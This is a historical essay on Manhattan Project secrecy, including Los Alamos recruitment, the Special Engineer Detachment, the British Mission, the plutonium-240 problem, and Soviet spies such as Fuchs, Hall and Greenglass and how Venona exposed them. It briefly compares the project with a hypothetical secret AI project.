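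People bound for Los Alamos reported first to 109 East Palace Avenue in Santa Fe. According to the Nuclear Museum's *109 East Palace*, Oppenheimer rented the offices there in early 1943 under the name "Mr. Bradley", and Dorothy McKibbin ran them. New scientists arrived with a letter directing them there, and McKibbin typed their details on an index card. Santa Fe Living Treasures' *Dorothy McKibbin* describes scientists turning up tired and under assumed names, often with no idea where they were going. She gave them a yellow map and told them they had only thirty-five miles left. They then waited in town for a bus or any car the office could find. McClenahan, in *Beloved ‘Gatekeeper’ Made Manhattan Project Work*, adds that some people who came in by the front door left by the back.

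Los Alamos residents shared a post office box as their address. When someone in Santa Fe asked a resident where he was from, he would answer only "Box 1663", Santa Fe Living Treasures reports. The word "physicist" was taboo. McKibbin sometimes whispered a mangled version of it to a new arrival after checking that no stranger was near, so she knew the arrivals included physicists. But according to the Nuclear Museum, she realised what they had been making only after Hiroshima.

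People in Santa Fe said that Los Alamos was a submarine base, a factory for submarine windscreen wipers, or a camp for pregnant members of the Women's Army Corps. Probably few people believed any of these stories, but they knew the Army was hiding something on the hill, even if they didn't know what. Secrecy was looser in the Soviet programme. Ord tells of a physicist who got lost on his first visit to its Moscow laboratory and asked some children the way. One of them told him that it was over the fence, where they were making the atomic bomb.

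### Soldiers under orders

The project also took in many people its scientists had not picked, most of them supplied by the Army. By 1943 junior scientists were nearly the only scientifically trained people left to hire, and many of them were about to be drafted, according to the Department of Energy's *The Army and the Origins of the Nuclear Security Enterprise*. So on 22 May General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply and service branch, authorised the Special Engineer Detachment, which let the Army draft technical workers and send them straight back to the project in uniform.

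The first roster of 334 men was far too small. The Nuclear Museum's *Special Engineer Detachment* (2014) describes how recruiters then looked for more men in universities, the Army's training centres, its college programme for able soldiers and a national register of scientists. They also asked colleges for the names of graduates the Army had already drafted.

The recruiters didn't have to persuade these men or tell them anything. Monroe Messinger, a young graduate from Long Island, was studying at the University of Illinois under the Army's college programme when visitors from Washington asked him about chemistry and photography. When he asked why, they said he might find out when the time came. Late one night he received an order to pack everything, including his battle gear, and board a special railway carriage. The men in it, about twenty in all, tried to guess whether the Army meant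 to send them behind enemy lines.

The train took them to a camp in Louisiana, where they spent two weeks without explanation and more men joined them. They compared backgrounds and worked out that they all had science degrees. Another train then left them at a siding in Santa Fe in a snowstorm, probably late in 1943. A bus took them up the mountain, and they sometimes had to get out and push. Oppenheimer met them at the top and told them that their skills were needed for a new "Atomic Era". Messinger thought Oppenheimer was avoiding the word "bomb".

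Messinger's group of 35 was the first from the detachment to reach Los Alamos. According to Spivey (2025), in *Engineers behind the Manhattan Project*, nearly 475 of the detachment's soldiers had arrived there by the end of 1943, and only about 29% of them had degrees. The rest included mechanics, machinists and electronics technicians. At Oak Ridge, about two-thirds of the soldiers had degrees.

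Sources disagree about the detachment's size. The Nuclear Museum gives a peak of about 1,800, while the Department of Energy counts over 3,000, with 1,800 of them at Los Alamos. The larger total is probably right, because the museum also lists 1,257 men at Oak Ridge in September 1945, which brings the two sites together to a little over 3,000. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, 42% of Los Alamos employees wore an Army uniform at the height of the work.

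Some of these soldiers had white badges, which admitted them to the most secret areas. After the war the FBI asked Messinger to help work out what another of the soldiers, the spy David Greenglass, had done there.

### The British Mission

The other outside channel was an agreement between governments. Fakley's *The British Mission* describes how relations had deteriorated before it. Britain and America exchanged information freely until mid-1942, when the Army took over and limited the exchange to gaseous diffusion and heavy water. The British were shocked and considered building a bomb alone, but concluded that they couldn't finish one in time to affect the war in Europe.

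Vannevar Bush and Henry Stimson eased tensions with the British in London in July 1943, and Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. The agreement gives speed as the reason for pooling "all available British and American brains and resources". When the two sides then exchanged progress reports, the British were staggered to learn that Groves's staff already expected to spend over a billion dollars. Britain was spending about half a million pounds that year. James Chadwick, the senior British scientist involved, decided that Britain should drop its own wartime project and send its scientists to America.

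About 35 scientists from the British mission joined Ernest Lawrence's isotope separation team at Berkeley, and 19 went to Los Alamos. They worked within existing American groups, and six of those at Los Alamos became heads of joint groups. But they could not join the groups working on plutonium's preparation, chemistry and metallurgy. Commercial interests may have been as much a reason for this restriction as security, since the Quebec Agreement also let the United States limit Britain's commercial gains after the war.

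Groves often praised the British contribution but added that America could have managed without it. Fakley, a British defence official, thinks nobody can measure it objectively. It brought scientists whom the British government had selected, including Klaus Fuchs, into the project's most secret laboratory.

### What people carried with them

The project's rules restricted papers and conversation, but its managers repeatedly had to send people from one site to another, and those people took their knowledge with them. After an expert committee rejected the Princeton group's method of separating uranium, for example, the group had nothing to do until Los Alamos was ready, and Wilson sent Feynman to Chicago to learn everything he could about the bomb. Feynman was to tell each group that he was going to work with them, get them to explain a problem until he could start on it himself, and then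 move on to the next group.

Feynman felt a little guilty about this, because people went to great trouble to explain things and then he left. In one case, though, he suggested an approach that solved in half an hour a problem the group had worked on for three months. Back in Princeton he told his colleagues how much energy the bomb would release and what it would be like. His visits thoroughly bypassed need-to-know, and a senior member of the project had arranged them to save time.

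Feynman moved to Los Alamos in April 1943, according to the dates in *Surely You're Joking*. He later flew to Oak Ridge, with secret papers strapped to his back, to explain a safety problem that Emilio Segrè had found there. Segrè had originally gone because the Oak Ridge staff could not correctly measure how much uranium-235 their samples contained, despite repeated instructions from Los Alamos. The Army objected to Segrè's trip because it wanted to keep all of Los Alamos's information in one place, but he insisted that the measurements would never be right unless he went.

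In March 1940, Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch wrote a memorandum at the University of Birmingham in England predicting that a fairly small mass of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Peierls moved to America before the end of 1943 to work on gaseous diffusion. The British had withdrawn all their scientists from that work by the autumn of 1944, and Peierls went on to head a group at Los Alamos. He therefore understood both uranium separation and weapon design, two subjects that Groves's system was meant to keep apart.

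Lawrence O'Rourke, a soldier in the Special Engineer Detachment, had narrower expertise. He joined the Columbia group in New York in 1944 and worked on gaseous diffusion, including the porous barrier that the process depends on. In 1945 the Army transferred him to Oak Ridge, where he kept working on the barrier at the K-25 plant. He also spent time at a factory in Decatur, Illinois, training people to test the barrier.

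These moves were mostly sensible, and stopping them would have caused more mistakes and delays. But each one gave somebody knowledge of more than one compartment.

### The plutonium that didn't suit the gun

In 1944 the plan for the plutonium bomb depended on a sample that had to be sent from Tennessee to New Mexico. Los Alamos was designing a 17-foot plutonium gun called Thin Man. The danger was plutonium-240, whose nuclei sometimes split on their own, a process called spontaneous fission, and release neutrons that start the chain reaction too soon for a gun.

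Plutonium-240 forms when plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron, so plutonium from a reactor contains more of it than the tiny samples physicists had first made with particle accelerators. Nobody could measure how serious the problem was until a reactor had produced plutonium to test.

The small X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge first delivered plutonium to Los Alamos in April 1944, according to Morgan (2021) in *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels*. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) reports that Segrè's measurements over the spring and summer showed a spontaneous fission rate five times higher than the laboratory had expected. When the news arrived, Wilson, by then also at Los Alamos, was already furious about errors in other basic measurements, some of which he considered "a disgrace".

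By Morgan's dates, Hanford's first reactor didn't supply any plutonium until February 1945, about seven months after the laboratory had made implosion its main approach. Accounts that attribute the finding to Hanford's plutonium, including *The Taming of Plutonium* (2021) and *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021), must therefore be wrong. If the laboratory had waited for that plutonium, it would have discovered the problem only five months before the Trinity test, the first test of a plutonium bomb. The small reactor may have saved the plutonium bomb, and by Ord's figures it cost about 1% of the project's budget.

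After the gun design was abandoned in July, Oppenheimer quickly reorganised the laboratory. He gave the physics of implosion to a new division under Robert Bacher and the explosives to another under George Kistiakowsky. Kistiakowsky was a chemist whom James Conant, a senior science administrator, had suggested when the physicists were struggling. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) cites Kistiakowsky's memo on organising the Explosives Division, dated 14 August, four weeks after the decision.

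The change also affected the metallurgists, who had been trying to make plutonium extremely pure because certain impurities produce stray neutrons too. Chemists at Ames in Iowa, Berkeley, Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos had all worked on the purification, after what *The Taming of “49”* (Hammel, 2000) describes as a controversy over who would do what. Now Los Alamos needed precise, stable shapes of plutonium metal instead, and the metallurgists started measuring the metal's physical properties more systematically.

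Recruits from Britain and the Army both contributed to the work on implosion. Most of the British scientists at Los Alamos worked on it and on assembling the bomb. One of them, James Tuck, suggested explosive lenses, arrangements of explosives that bend the blast so that it squeezes the core evenly. Messinger and other soldiers fired test charges around metal cylinders in a hidden canyon and recorded the results with high-speed cameras. An accidental explosion put Messinger in hospital.

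The Oak Ridge staff who produced the plutonium didn't need to know why Los Alamos wanted it, but someone had to know both what was in the sample and what the gun-type bomb required. If Groves had kept the chemists and weapon designers in separate compartments, the warning that the plutonium was unsuitable for that design could easily have taken longer to reach the people who had to act on it.

### Who noticed?

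People who think about secret AI projects sometimes ask why nobody noticed when the best physicists left their jobs and gathered at a military base, since everyone would surely notice if the world's best AI researchers did the same.

The most convincing explanation is that the war made it normal for scientists to leave their universities. People expected them to help, and many had gone to work on radar or codebreaking, which were also secret. Isidor Rabi, one of the country's leading physicists, turned down the job of associate director at Los Alamos because he thought radar mattered more. A colleague could truthfully say that a missing professor was doing military research and reveal almost nothing, since the professor could have been in any of a dozen places. In peacetime, the same answer would reveal much more about an AI researcher.

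A second suggestion is that people weren't looking for a project like this because they had never seen one before. That helps explain why so many of them saw part of it without guessing its purpose. The man at Princeton station knew about the crates, and many people in Santa Fe knew about the site on the hill, but they had little reason to think of uranium. False names and careful ticket-buying probably helped less, since they could hide who was in New Mexico but not the town itself.

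Physicists abroad were in a better position to guess the project's purpose, because they could read the journals. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes undergoes spontaneous fission, the process that later made the plutonium gun design unworkable. Their discovery drew no American reaction. According to JF Ptak Science Books, Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's leader, Kurchatov, later testified that this silence helped convince the Soviets that America was building a bomb.

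The best-known inference came later, in 1942, when Flerov, a Red Army lieutenant, got hold of some recent foreign journals and saw that they no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. According to Scientific Russia's short profile of him, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one too.

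Ord, following the historian Richard Rhodes, dates the Soviet inference from the missing names to 1940, which looks early. The American government's account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, says that publication continued freely for about a year after the spring of 1939. Gregory Breit proposed his censorship committee only in April 1940, and the Berkeley paper on neptunium appeared that June. A Soviet reader at the end of 1940 would have had only a few months of silence to interpret, whereas Flerov had about two years when he wrote his letter in 1942. Perhaps the unanswered paper raised suspicions in 1940 and the lack of publications confirmed them in 1942. According to APS News (2024), the *Physical Review* didn't print the withheld papers until 1946, after its editor sent a batch of them for publication that March.

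What Flerov told Moscow wasn't entirely new. The historian David Holloway says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* that a spy had delivered Britain's MAUD report there in October 1941. Nobody acted on it, partly because the Germans were advancing on the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a study of the uranium bomb on 28 September 1942, after more intelligence arrived about German work. Flerov's letter was probably one influence among several, but it had an advantage over the intelligence reports because its evidence was a gap in an American journal, which Beria had little reason to think the British had planted.

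German physicists could have drawn the same conclusion from the same gap, but there is little sign that they did. When Werner Heisenberg, one of the leading figures in the German programme, heard the six o'clock news about Hiroshima at Farm Hall, he suspected that some dilettante had fooled the Americans. By the nine o'clock news the group accepted that it was an atomic bomb, though Heisenberg was still unclear about how much fissile material it would need. When the armaments minister Albert Speer asked him in 1942 what resources he wanted, he named a very small sum. Historians disagree about whether he couldn't work out the answer, didn't try very hard or deliberately held back.

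If he thought a bomb was out of reach during the war, he would not have learned much from missing papers. But Flerov had published a discovery that should have started an argument, and he noticed the lack of response.

Japan is harder to explain. Its programme had about 100 researchers, so some of them could have recognised the signs, but it is unclear whether they looked. By 1942 the Soviet Union had agents who could find out whether a physicist's guess was correct, while Germany and Japan seem to have had none.

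## Who were the spies, and why did security miss them?

Those agents worked for two Soviet services, the GRU, which was the military's intelligence arm, and the one historians usually call by its later name, the KGB. The two services told each other very little. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, says that the KGB's early atomic information came mostly from Britain. Moscow sent the KGB's New York office the names of leading American scientists to recruit, but the office never recruited any of them. It started to succeed in 1944, partly because people with access approached it.

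Spies made up far less than 0.1% of the project's workforce. That share of the roughly 485,000 people who passed through would be 485 spies, and historians can name about ten. There were probably others. Haynes says that very little has come out about the GRU's operations, and nobody has identified the people behind some of the codenames in Soviet cables. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret Manhattan Project papers at the Soviet consulate in New York and walked out. The KGB wanted to recruit him but never learned who he was.

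This last story comes from OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), an account by the US Department of Energy's historians. It describes most of the spies as volunteers who acted from belief rather than for money and didn't know about each other.

### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who joined the Communist Party in 1930 and fled to England in 1933, after the Nazis took power. During the war the British interned him in Canada for several months as a German national, then let him return and cleared him for atomic research, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Rudolf Peierls invited him to join the British bomb project in May 1941, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014). Fuchs offered his help to Soviet intelligence in late 1941, according to OSTI. Smithsonian also places the offer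 before he became a British citizen in 1942, but Haynes, speaking from memory, dates it to 1943.

Fuchs went to New York with the British Mission in late 1943 and worked on gaseous diffusion at Columbia. The GRU, which had recruited him, handed him over to the KGB along with instructions for his first meeting. Fuchs was to carry a book in one hand and a tennis ball in the other, and his contact was to wear gloves and hold a third glove. KGB officers complained to each other that they couldn't think of a dumber arrangement, but it worked. In February 1944 Fuchs met Harry Gold, a chemist from Philadelphia who had been collecting industrial secrets for the Soviets since 1935.

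Gold was overworked and missed a couple of meetings. Then Fuchs stopped turning up because he had moved to Los Alamos in August. He didn't know whom to contact there, and the KGB didn't know where he was. Gold and Fuchs got back in touch months later, when Fuchs visited his sister, and Gold started making trips to New Mexico.

Fuchs worked in the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, where he calculated how much energy the bomb would release and studied methods of implosion. He gave Gold detailed information about the bomb's construction, including sketches and dimensions. His colleagues suspected nothing. In his confession, he said he had divided his mind into two compartments, one for friendship and ordinary decency and another that would step in if he came close to giving himself away. He called this "a controlled schizophrenia" (quoted in Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*).

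Fuchs spied because he believed in communism. He also thought the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other to the death. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviets once gave Gold $1,500 to offer him, with instructions to be very diplomatic about it, and Fuchs refused. He later did take money, which he said was to prove his loyalty.

In 1946 Fuchs returned to Britain to take a senior post in its bomb programme, and he kept spying. The following year a Soviet agent asked him about "the tritium bomb", meaning the hydrogen bomb. The wording surprised him, and he guessed from it that the Soviets had other sources.

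Soon after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, American codebreakers read a 1944 cable that contained scientific information from the project. The FBI looked for a scientist who had worked first at Columbia and then at Los Alamos, and few had. It passed Fuchs's name to MI5, the British security service, whose interrogator William Skardon questioned him in December 1949. Fuchs denied everything at first but confessed in January 1950. Haynes says Fuchs still played down what he had done in Britain, perhaps because he feared a harsher sentence. The court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. He served nine, then moved to East Germany and went back to physics.

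### Theodore Hall

Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at 18, and his professors recommended him to the project. He was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos and learned the project's purpose only when he got there. He worked on experiments for the plutonium bomb.

In October 1944 Hall went home to New York on leave and decided to contact the Soviets. He tried the Communist Party's office and eventually reached Sergey Kurnakov, who wrote about military affairs for a Soviet paper. Hall gave him a report on the scientists at Los Alamos and the basic idea of implosion. The KGB had lost touch with Fuchs at that point, so Hall was probably its first working source inside the laboratory.

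The KGB called Hall MLAD, Russian for "youngster", which Wellerstein thinks was a pretty bad codename for the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. Hall's first courier was Saville Sax, a friend from Harvard. The two arranged their meetings with coded references to Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*. In August 1945 Lona Cohen, an American communist, took over as courier and met Hall in Albuquerque. The authorities had tightened security around Los Alamos after Hiroshima, and agents were searching train passengers. Cohen hid Hall's papers under the tissues in a tissue box and pretended to have lost her ticket. When she seemed to have forgotten the box, the police handed it to her.

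OSTI judges Hall's information less detailed than Fuchs's but useful as confirmation. Two spies who didn't know about each other had described the same design, which made an American trick less likely.

In the 1990s, Hall said he had spied because an American monopoly on the bomb was dangerous. Wellerstein doesn't quite trust this explanation, because he thinks a balance-of-power argument was much easier to make in 1997 than in 1944, and he suspects that ego had a lot to do with it. But Hall did make a version of the argument at the time. In a 1944 report that the former KGB officer Alexander Vassiliev copied from the agency's archive, Hall says the Soviet Union must keep up with the bomb so that nobody can blackmail it at a peace conference. He also says the Soviet Union is the only country that can be trusted with such a weapon, a more embarrassing reason that he left out of his later account.

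After the war Hall studied at the University of Chicago, where he passed on some information about the hydrogen bomb. The FBI questioned him in the early 1950s, but prosecutors never charged him. He became a biophysicist, moved to Britain and died in 1999.

### The other main cases

*Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified a fourth spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, more than seventy years after he arrived there. The table summarizes his case and four others. Its sources are that article, OSTI, FAS, Smithsonian magazine and the museum.

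| Spy | Post and access | What he passed | Motive | Contact | Discovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos; made moulds for explosive lenses | A sketch, twelve pages of notes and part of a trigger | Communism; hoped two nuclear powers would offset each other | His wife Ruth, Julius Rosenberg and Harry Gold | Gold's confession, 1950 | 15-year sentence; left prison in 1960 |
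| Alan Nunn May | British physicist on the Canadian reactor project; visited the Chicago laboratory | What he had learned about atomic research, and a little enriched uranium | Wanted atomic energy not to be an American monopoly | A GRU officer in Canada | Gouzenko's defection, 1945 | Ten-year sentence |
| George Koval | Army radiation-safety officer at Oak Ridge and Dayton | Information on Oak Ridge's plants and the bomb's polonium initiator | Communist family; trained GRU agent | A contact codenamed "Faraday" | The FBI, years after he had left | Sailed for Europe in 1948; died in Moscow in 2006 |
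| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | Unknown | Communist family | Isidore Needleman, a lawyer | An FBI informant, 1954–55 | Left America in 1951; died in Moscow in 2015 |
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister, Lord Hankey | Britain's 1941 finding that a uranium bomb was feasible | Communism | Soviet intelligence in London | Papers in his handwriting, 1951 | No charges; left government service |

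David Greenglass was Ethel Rosenberg's younger brother. Her husband, Julius, was an engineer who ran a large network of industrial spies. When David's wife, Ruth, mentioned that David was working on a big secret project in New Mexico, Julius knew from his KGB briefings what it must be. Julius couldn't visit David, because Army counter-intelligence already knew Julius was a communist, but nobody would wonder why a soldier's wife had come to see him. So the Rosenbergs recruited Ruth, and she put the idea to David. He refused at first but changed his mind overnight. He believed at the time that the Soviet leaders were all geniuses who used force only "with pain in their hearts".

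The Rosenbergs denied everything and refused to name anyone, and the government executed both in June 1953. Historians no longer doubt that Julius was a spy, but the case against Ethel was much weaker. At the trial Greenglass testified that she had typed his notes. He had told a grand jury the year before that he had never spoken to her about the matter, and the defence lawyers never saw that testimony. Much later he said that his wife, Ruth, had probably done the typing. OSTI lists WASP as Ethel's codename and OSA as Ruth's, but *osa* is the Russian word for wasp, so there was probably only one codename, which was Ruth's.

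Nunn May met General Groves on one of his visits to Chicago. He said he found spying "extremely painful". His Soviet contact forced about $200 on him, hidden in a bottle of whisky. He stopped spying after the war because the American government was by then publishing some of the information and international control seemed possible. FAS calls him Canadian, but he was British, and a London court sentenced him. OSTI also counts his colleague Bruno Pontecorvo as a spy. Pontecorvo moved to the Soviet Union in 1950 and always denied spying.

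Cairncross, who later taught French literature, shows that a spy could be useful without knowing much science. He never worked on the bomb, but his employer received reports on it. He insisted until he died in 1995 that he had given Moscow nothing important. Russian archives later confirmed that he had passed on highly secret papers about the British government's atomic plans.

The evidence on Seborer is odder. In 1955 Needleman, a former lawyer for the Soviet trading company Amtorg, told Jack Childs, a fellow communist, that Seborer had given the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb". Needleman wrote this on a piece of paper and then burned it, but Childs was an FBI informant. The story fits well with a 1947 KGB message in which Moscow asked its officers to find "Godsend", a former source at Los Alamos who was one of three brothers in a group organised by someone at Amtorg.

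Klehr and Haynes have a strong case that Godsend was Seborer, but it is unclear how much he mattered. The same KGB message describes the brothers' group as hardly used. Klehr and Haynes suggest that Seborer may have reported to the GRU earlier, and they infer from a Soviet medal he received in 1964 that his contribution was of some importance. But their source for the medal is a blog post that a Russian physicist wrote two days after Seborer died.

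### How the Army posted spies to the bomb

Koval, Greenglass and Seborer all reached the project through the Special Engineer Detachment, and the Soviets had no control over that.

Koval was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932 and took an engineering degree in Moscow. The GRU trained him and sent him back under his own name. When the Army drafted him, he didn't mention the Moscow degree. He did very well in technical tests, so the Army sent him for emergency engineering training. It then assigned him to Oak Ridge, where his job was to check for radiation.

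Haynes calls this "sheer luck", and says the same of Greenglass, a drafted machinist whose unit happened to go to Los Alamos. The KGB couldn't have arranged it, but the odds were better than "sheer luck" suggests. Soviet intelligence had spent years looking for young communists with technical skills, and by 1943 the Army was searching its own ranks for young men with such skills. Three known spies among the detachment's 3,000 or so men is about one in a thousand, a far higher rate than in the project as a whole.

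### The spies they did catch

Counter-intelligence officers did have successes. Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at the Chicago laboratory, was spying for the GRU. FBI agents following Arthur Adams, a GRU officer, saw him meet Hiskey and told the Army. Hiskey held a reserve commission, so the Army called him up and sent him to rural Canada for the rest of the war. At Berkeley, one of Oppenheimer's students, Joseph Weinberg, described his work to a Communist Party organiser and gave him some notes. The FBI had bugged the organiser's house, and Weinberg lost his place on the project.

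Martin Kamen, also at Berkeley, had lunch in San Francisco with a KGB officer posing as a diplomat. An FBI team and an Army team were both watching him, unaware of each other until they ran into each other at the restaurant door. The project fired Kamen. He later testified that he had only talked about nuclear medicine, and Haynes thinks this may well be true. OSTI seems to refer to Kamen without naming him, and treats his guilt as a fact. Haynes explains that counter-intelligence officers would sooner remove a suspect at once than wait for enough evidence to convict him. This protects secrets but leaves the question of the suspect's guilt unresolved.

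All three men dealt in person with a Soviet officer or a communist organiser, and the FBI was already watching one side or the other. This kind of surveillance was much less likely to catch Fuchs, Hall or Greenglass, because they met couriers. Wellerstein explains that the authorities watched both weapons scientists and Soviet diplomats, so a meeting between them would have been conspicuous. Gold, a courier, looked dull and could meet either group without attracting attention. Groves's officers tapped phones and opened letters but caught no spies at Los Alamos.

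According to a page of the project's official history written in 1944, quick action against each espionage attempt had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes the page, which also praises the security agents who had posed as gamblers, painters and exterminators. One had worked as a hotel clerk for over two years. But by the end of 1944, Fuchs had been meeting Gold in New York, and Hall had delivered his first report from Los Alamos.

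### Why they missed the others

Security officers were mainly looking for German spies, because America was at war with Germany and feared a German bomb. According to Haynes, the FBI and the Army put German spies first, Japanese and Italian spies roughly level behind them, and Soviet spies fourth. They dealt with German spies well. The FBI identified one German agent, a radio operator, almost as soon as he arrived, turned him, and from then on controlled what German spies in America could send home. The Army's officers also concentrated more on careless talk than on disloyalty, as Groves told Congress after the war, and Fuchs was quiet and discreet.

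Security work was also split between the Army and the FBI. The Army guarded the project and for a couple of years didn't tell the FBI that it existed. So the FBI knew a good deal about communists and Soviet officials but not who was building the bomb, while the Army knew the staff but not enough about communists and Soviet officials. Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League in 1943, and his brother-in-law was a communist known to Army counter-intelligence. Somebody who compared the right two files might have kept him out of Los Alamos. The Soviets were divided in the same way. Hiskey was under GRU orders to brush off the KGB, which spent years courting him and couldn't understand why such an ardent communist kept refusing.

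Vetting failed in different ways. The British cleared Fuchs, a refugee who had been an active communist in Germany, and the Americans accepted that clearance without investigating him themselves. Koval's case looks like the most avoidable mistake, because he had spent most of the 1930s in the Soviet Union. A determined investigator could have checked the stories he invented to cover those years.

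A ban on left-wingers would have badly hurt the project. OSTI notes that the American Communist Party had thousands of members, that a disproportionate number were highly educated, and that many physicists had belonged to it before the war. A ban would probably have kept out Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass, but it would have kept out Oppenheimer too. OSTI's historians conclude that the project could hardly have prevented all Soviet penetration. That seems right, but a shortage of skilled people doesn't excuse every case. Los Alamos badly needed experienced theoretical physicists, but Greenglass was a machinist, and the Army could have found another.

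Compartmentalisation probably limited what Greenglass could give away, but it limited Fuchs much less. A theorist calculating how a bomb will explode needs the physicists' measurements, the properties of the metal and the details of the explosives, which come from different groups. Fuchs had also brought his knowledge of gaseous diffusion from New York. If the project had confined him to a narrow task, it couldn't have got much use out of him.

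### Gouzenko and Venona

In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a GRU code clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with secret papers that led investigators to Nunn May, the first atomic spy to be exposed. Later that year Elizabeth Bentley, an American who had run dozens of government sources for the KGB, confessed to the FBI. The KGB had pushed her out, and she wrongly believed the FBI was closing in. The FBI realised how much it had missed and shifted the large staff it had built up against Germany to work against the Soviet Union.

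Venona, the American Army's effort to read Soviet cables, exposed Fuchs. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Carter Clarke of Army intelligence started it in 1943 because he feared that Stalin would make a separate peace with Hitler. Soviet clerks used a codebook to turn each message into numbers, then added numbers from a one-time pad, a list of random digits that only the sender and the receiver had. An outsider can't break the message if the digits are used only once.

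But the Soviets had used some of the pads twice. Suppose two coded messages, *A* and *B*, have the same pad digits, *K*, added to them. The clerks send *A + K* and *B + K*. An eavesdropper who subtracts one from the other gets

(*A + K*) − (*B + K*) = *A − B*

and the random digits disappear. What is left depends only on the two coded messages, so analysts can attack it by guessing common words and phrases. They still had to reconstruct the codebook, which took years. Meredith Gardner first broke into the code on 20 December 1946. The codebreakers eventually read nearly 3,000 messages, many of them only in part.

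Once Fuchs had confessed, the FBI could use ordinary police work. Fuchs didn't know Gold's name, but he described him and his technical background and gave the dates of their meetings. The FBI had already interviewed Gold about industrial spying and thought he fitted the description. Gold claimed to have no connection with New Mexico until agents searched his home and found a map of Santa Fe. Then he told them everything. Wellerstein, following Gold's biographer, thinks Gold had always been desperate for approval, and that after working hard to please the Soviets, he now wanted the FBI agents to be his friends.

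Gold also told them about a soldier he had met in Albuquerque. He didn't know the name, but he remembered the address, where the tenant had been Ruth Greenglass. The KGB had broken its own rules by telling Gold, at the last moment, to visit David Greenglass on a trip to see Fuchs. It had nobody else to send, and the visit meant that one courier could expose two spies. Haynes says that without this mistake there would never have been a Rosenberg case. That may be a little strong, because the Venona cables also pointed to Julius Rosenberg. But the government needed witnesses because it didn't want to reveal in court that it had read Soviet cables.

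One of the Venona cables contained Hall's real name, so the FBI had good reason to think he was guilty. But to prosecute him it needed either a confession or someone who could testify against him, and Hall admitted nothing. Gold had never met him. Lona Cohen had, but she and her husband disappeared from New York in June 1950. The British caught them spying in a London suburb in 1961, and they still wouldn't talk. Hall was no longer working on weapons and had apparently stopped spying, so the government dropped the matter. It kept Venona secret until 1995.

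### The spies who weren't

Some accounts of atomic espionage, including Ord's list of the spies, include a spy called Perseus. In 1991 a serving KGB officer, Vladimir Chikov, described him as a senior American physicist who had worked with Fermi in Chicago and later at Los Alamos, and said the Americans had never found him. FAS took Perseus seriously enough to discuss his motives, and quoted him as saying that he wanted to save humanity from a nuclear holocaust.

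Klehr and Haynes write, "There was no Perseus." After the Venona cables came out in 1995, they concluded that Soviet intelligence had invented him to protect Hall, who was still alive. Chikov had borrowed parts of Hall's story and added details that ruled Hall out, such as seniority and a period in Chicago. KGB veterans also had a motive to exaggerate their greatest success, since they were competing with Russian physicists for credit for the Soviet bomb.

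The Perseus described by OSTI's historians is a different person, an engineer or scientist on the edge of the project who was at first codenamed FOGEL and turned down a job at Los Alamos for family reasons. This man was real, and Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev identified him in their 2009 book *Spies* as Russell McNutt, a civil engineer whom Julius Rosenberg had recruited. McNutt helped design the K-25 plant at Oak Ridge from an office in New York. Haynes says in his interview that the KGB wanted McNutt to move to Oak Ridge, but he had a family and had put money into a summer resort in upstate New York. His second codename seems to have been shortened to PERS in the cables, which would explain why people confused him with Perseus.

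QUANTUM, another source OSTI treats as unidentified, gave the Soviets information on gaseous diffusion in 1943 and was probably the physicist Boris Podolsky. Haynes describes how Podolsky took a memorandum on that subject to the Soviet embassy the same year. Podolsky wanted a senior scientific post in Russia. The KGB replied in effect that it had plenty of theorists and wanted people inside the Manhattan Project.

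In 1994, Pavel Sudoplatov, a retired Soviet spymaster, made a more serious accusation. The Nuclear Museum quotes his claim that Oppenheimer, Bohr, Fermi and Szilard knowingly let their information reach the Soviets, partly through documents. He also claimed that Oppenheimer, Fermi and Szilard helped plant Soviet agents in their laboratories.

Sudoplatov offered hardly any evidence. Physics Today (1994) found that none of the documents in his book's appendices mentioned any of the four. Sudoplatov claimed that Szilard had worked at Los Alamos, but the Los Angeles Times (1994) pointed out that he never did. He also claimed that Bohr gave secrets to a Soviet physicist in Copenhagen in 1945, a key story that FAS called provably false. Sudoplatov was 86 when his co-authors interviewed him about events half a century earlier.

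The FBI reviewed its files in 1995 and announced that it had no credible evidence against any of the four, and that it held some classified information that counted against Sudoplatov's story. Physics Today's *Pseudo-History Redux* (1995) reports that Les Aspin, who had asked for the review, said the four names were missing from Soviet lists of people who had helped. Aspin admitted that this wasn't proof, because proving a negative is nearly impossible. Sudoplatov's co-authors stood by him and wanted historians to see more of the files.

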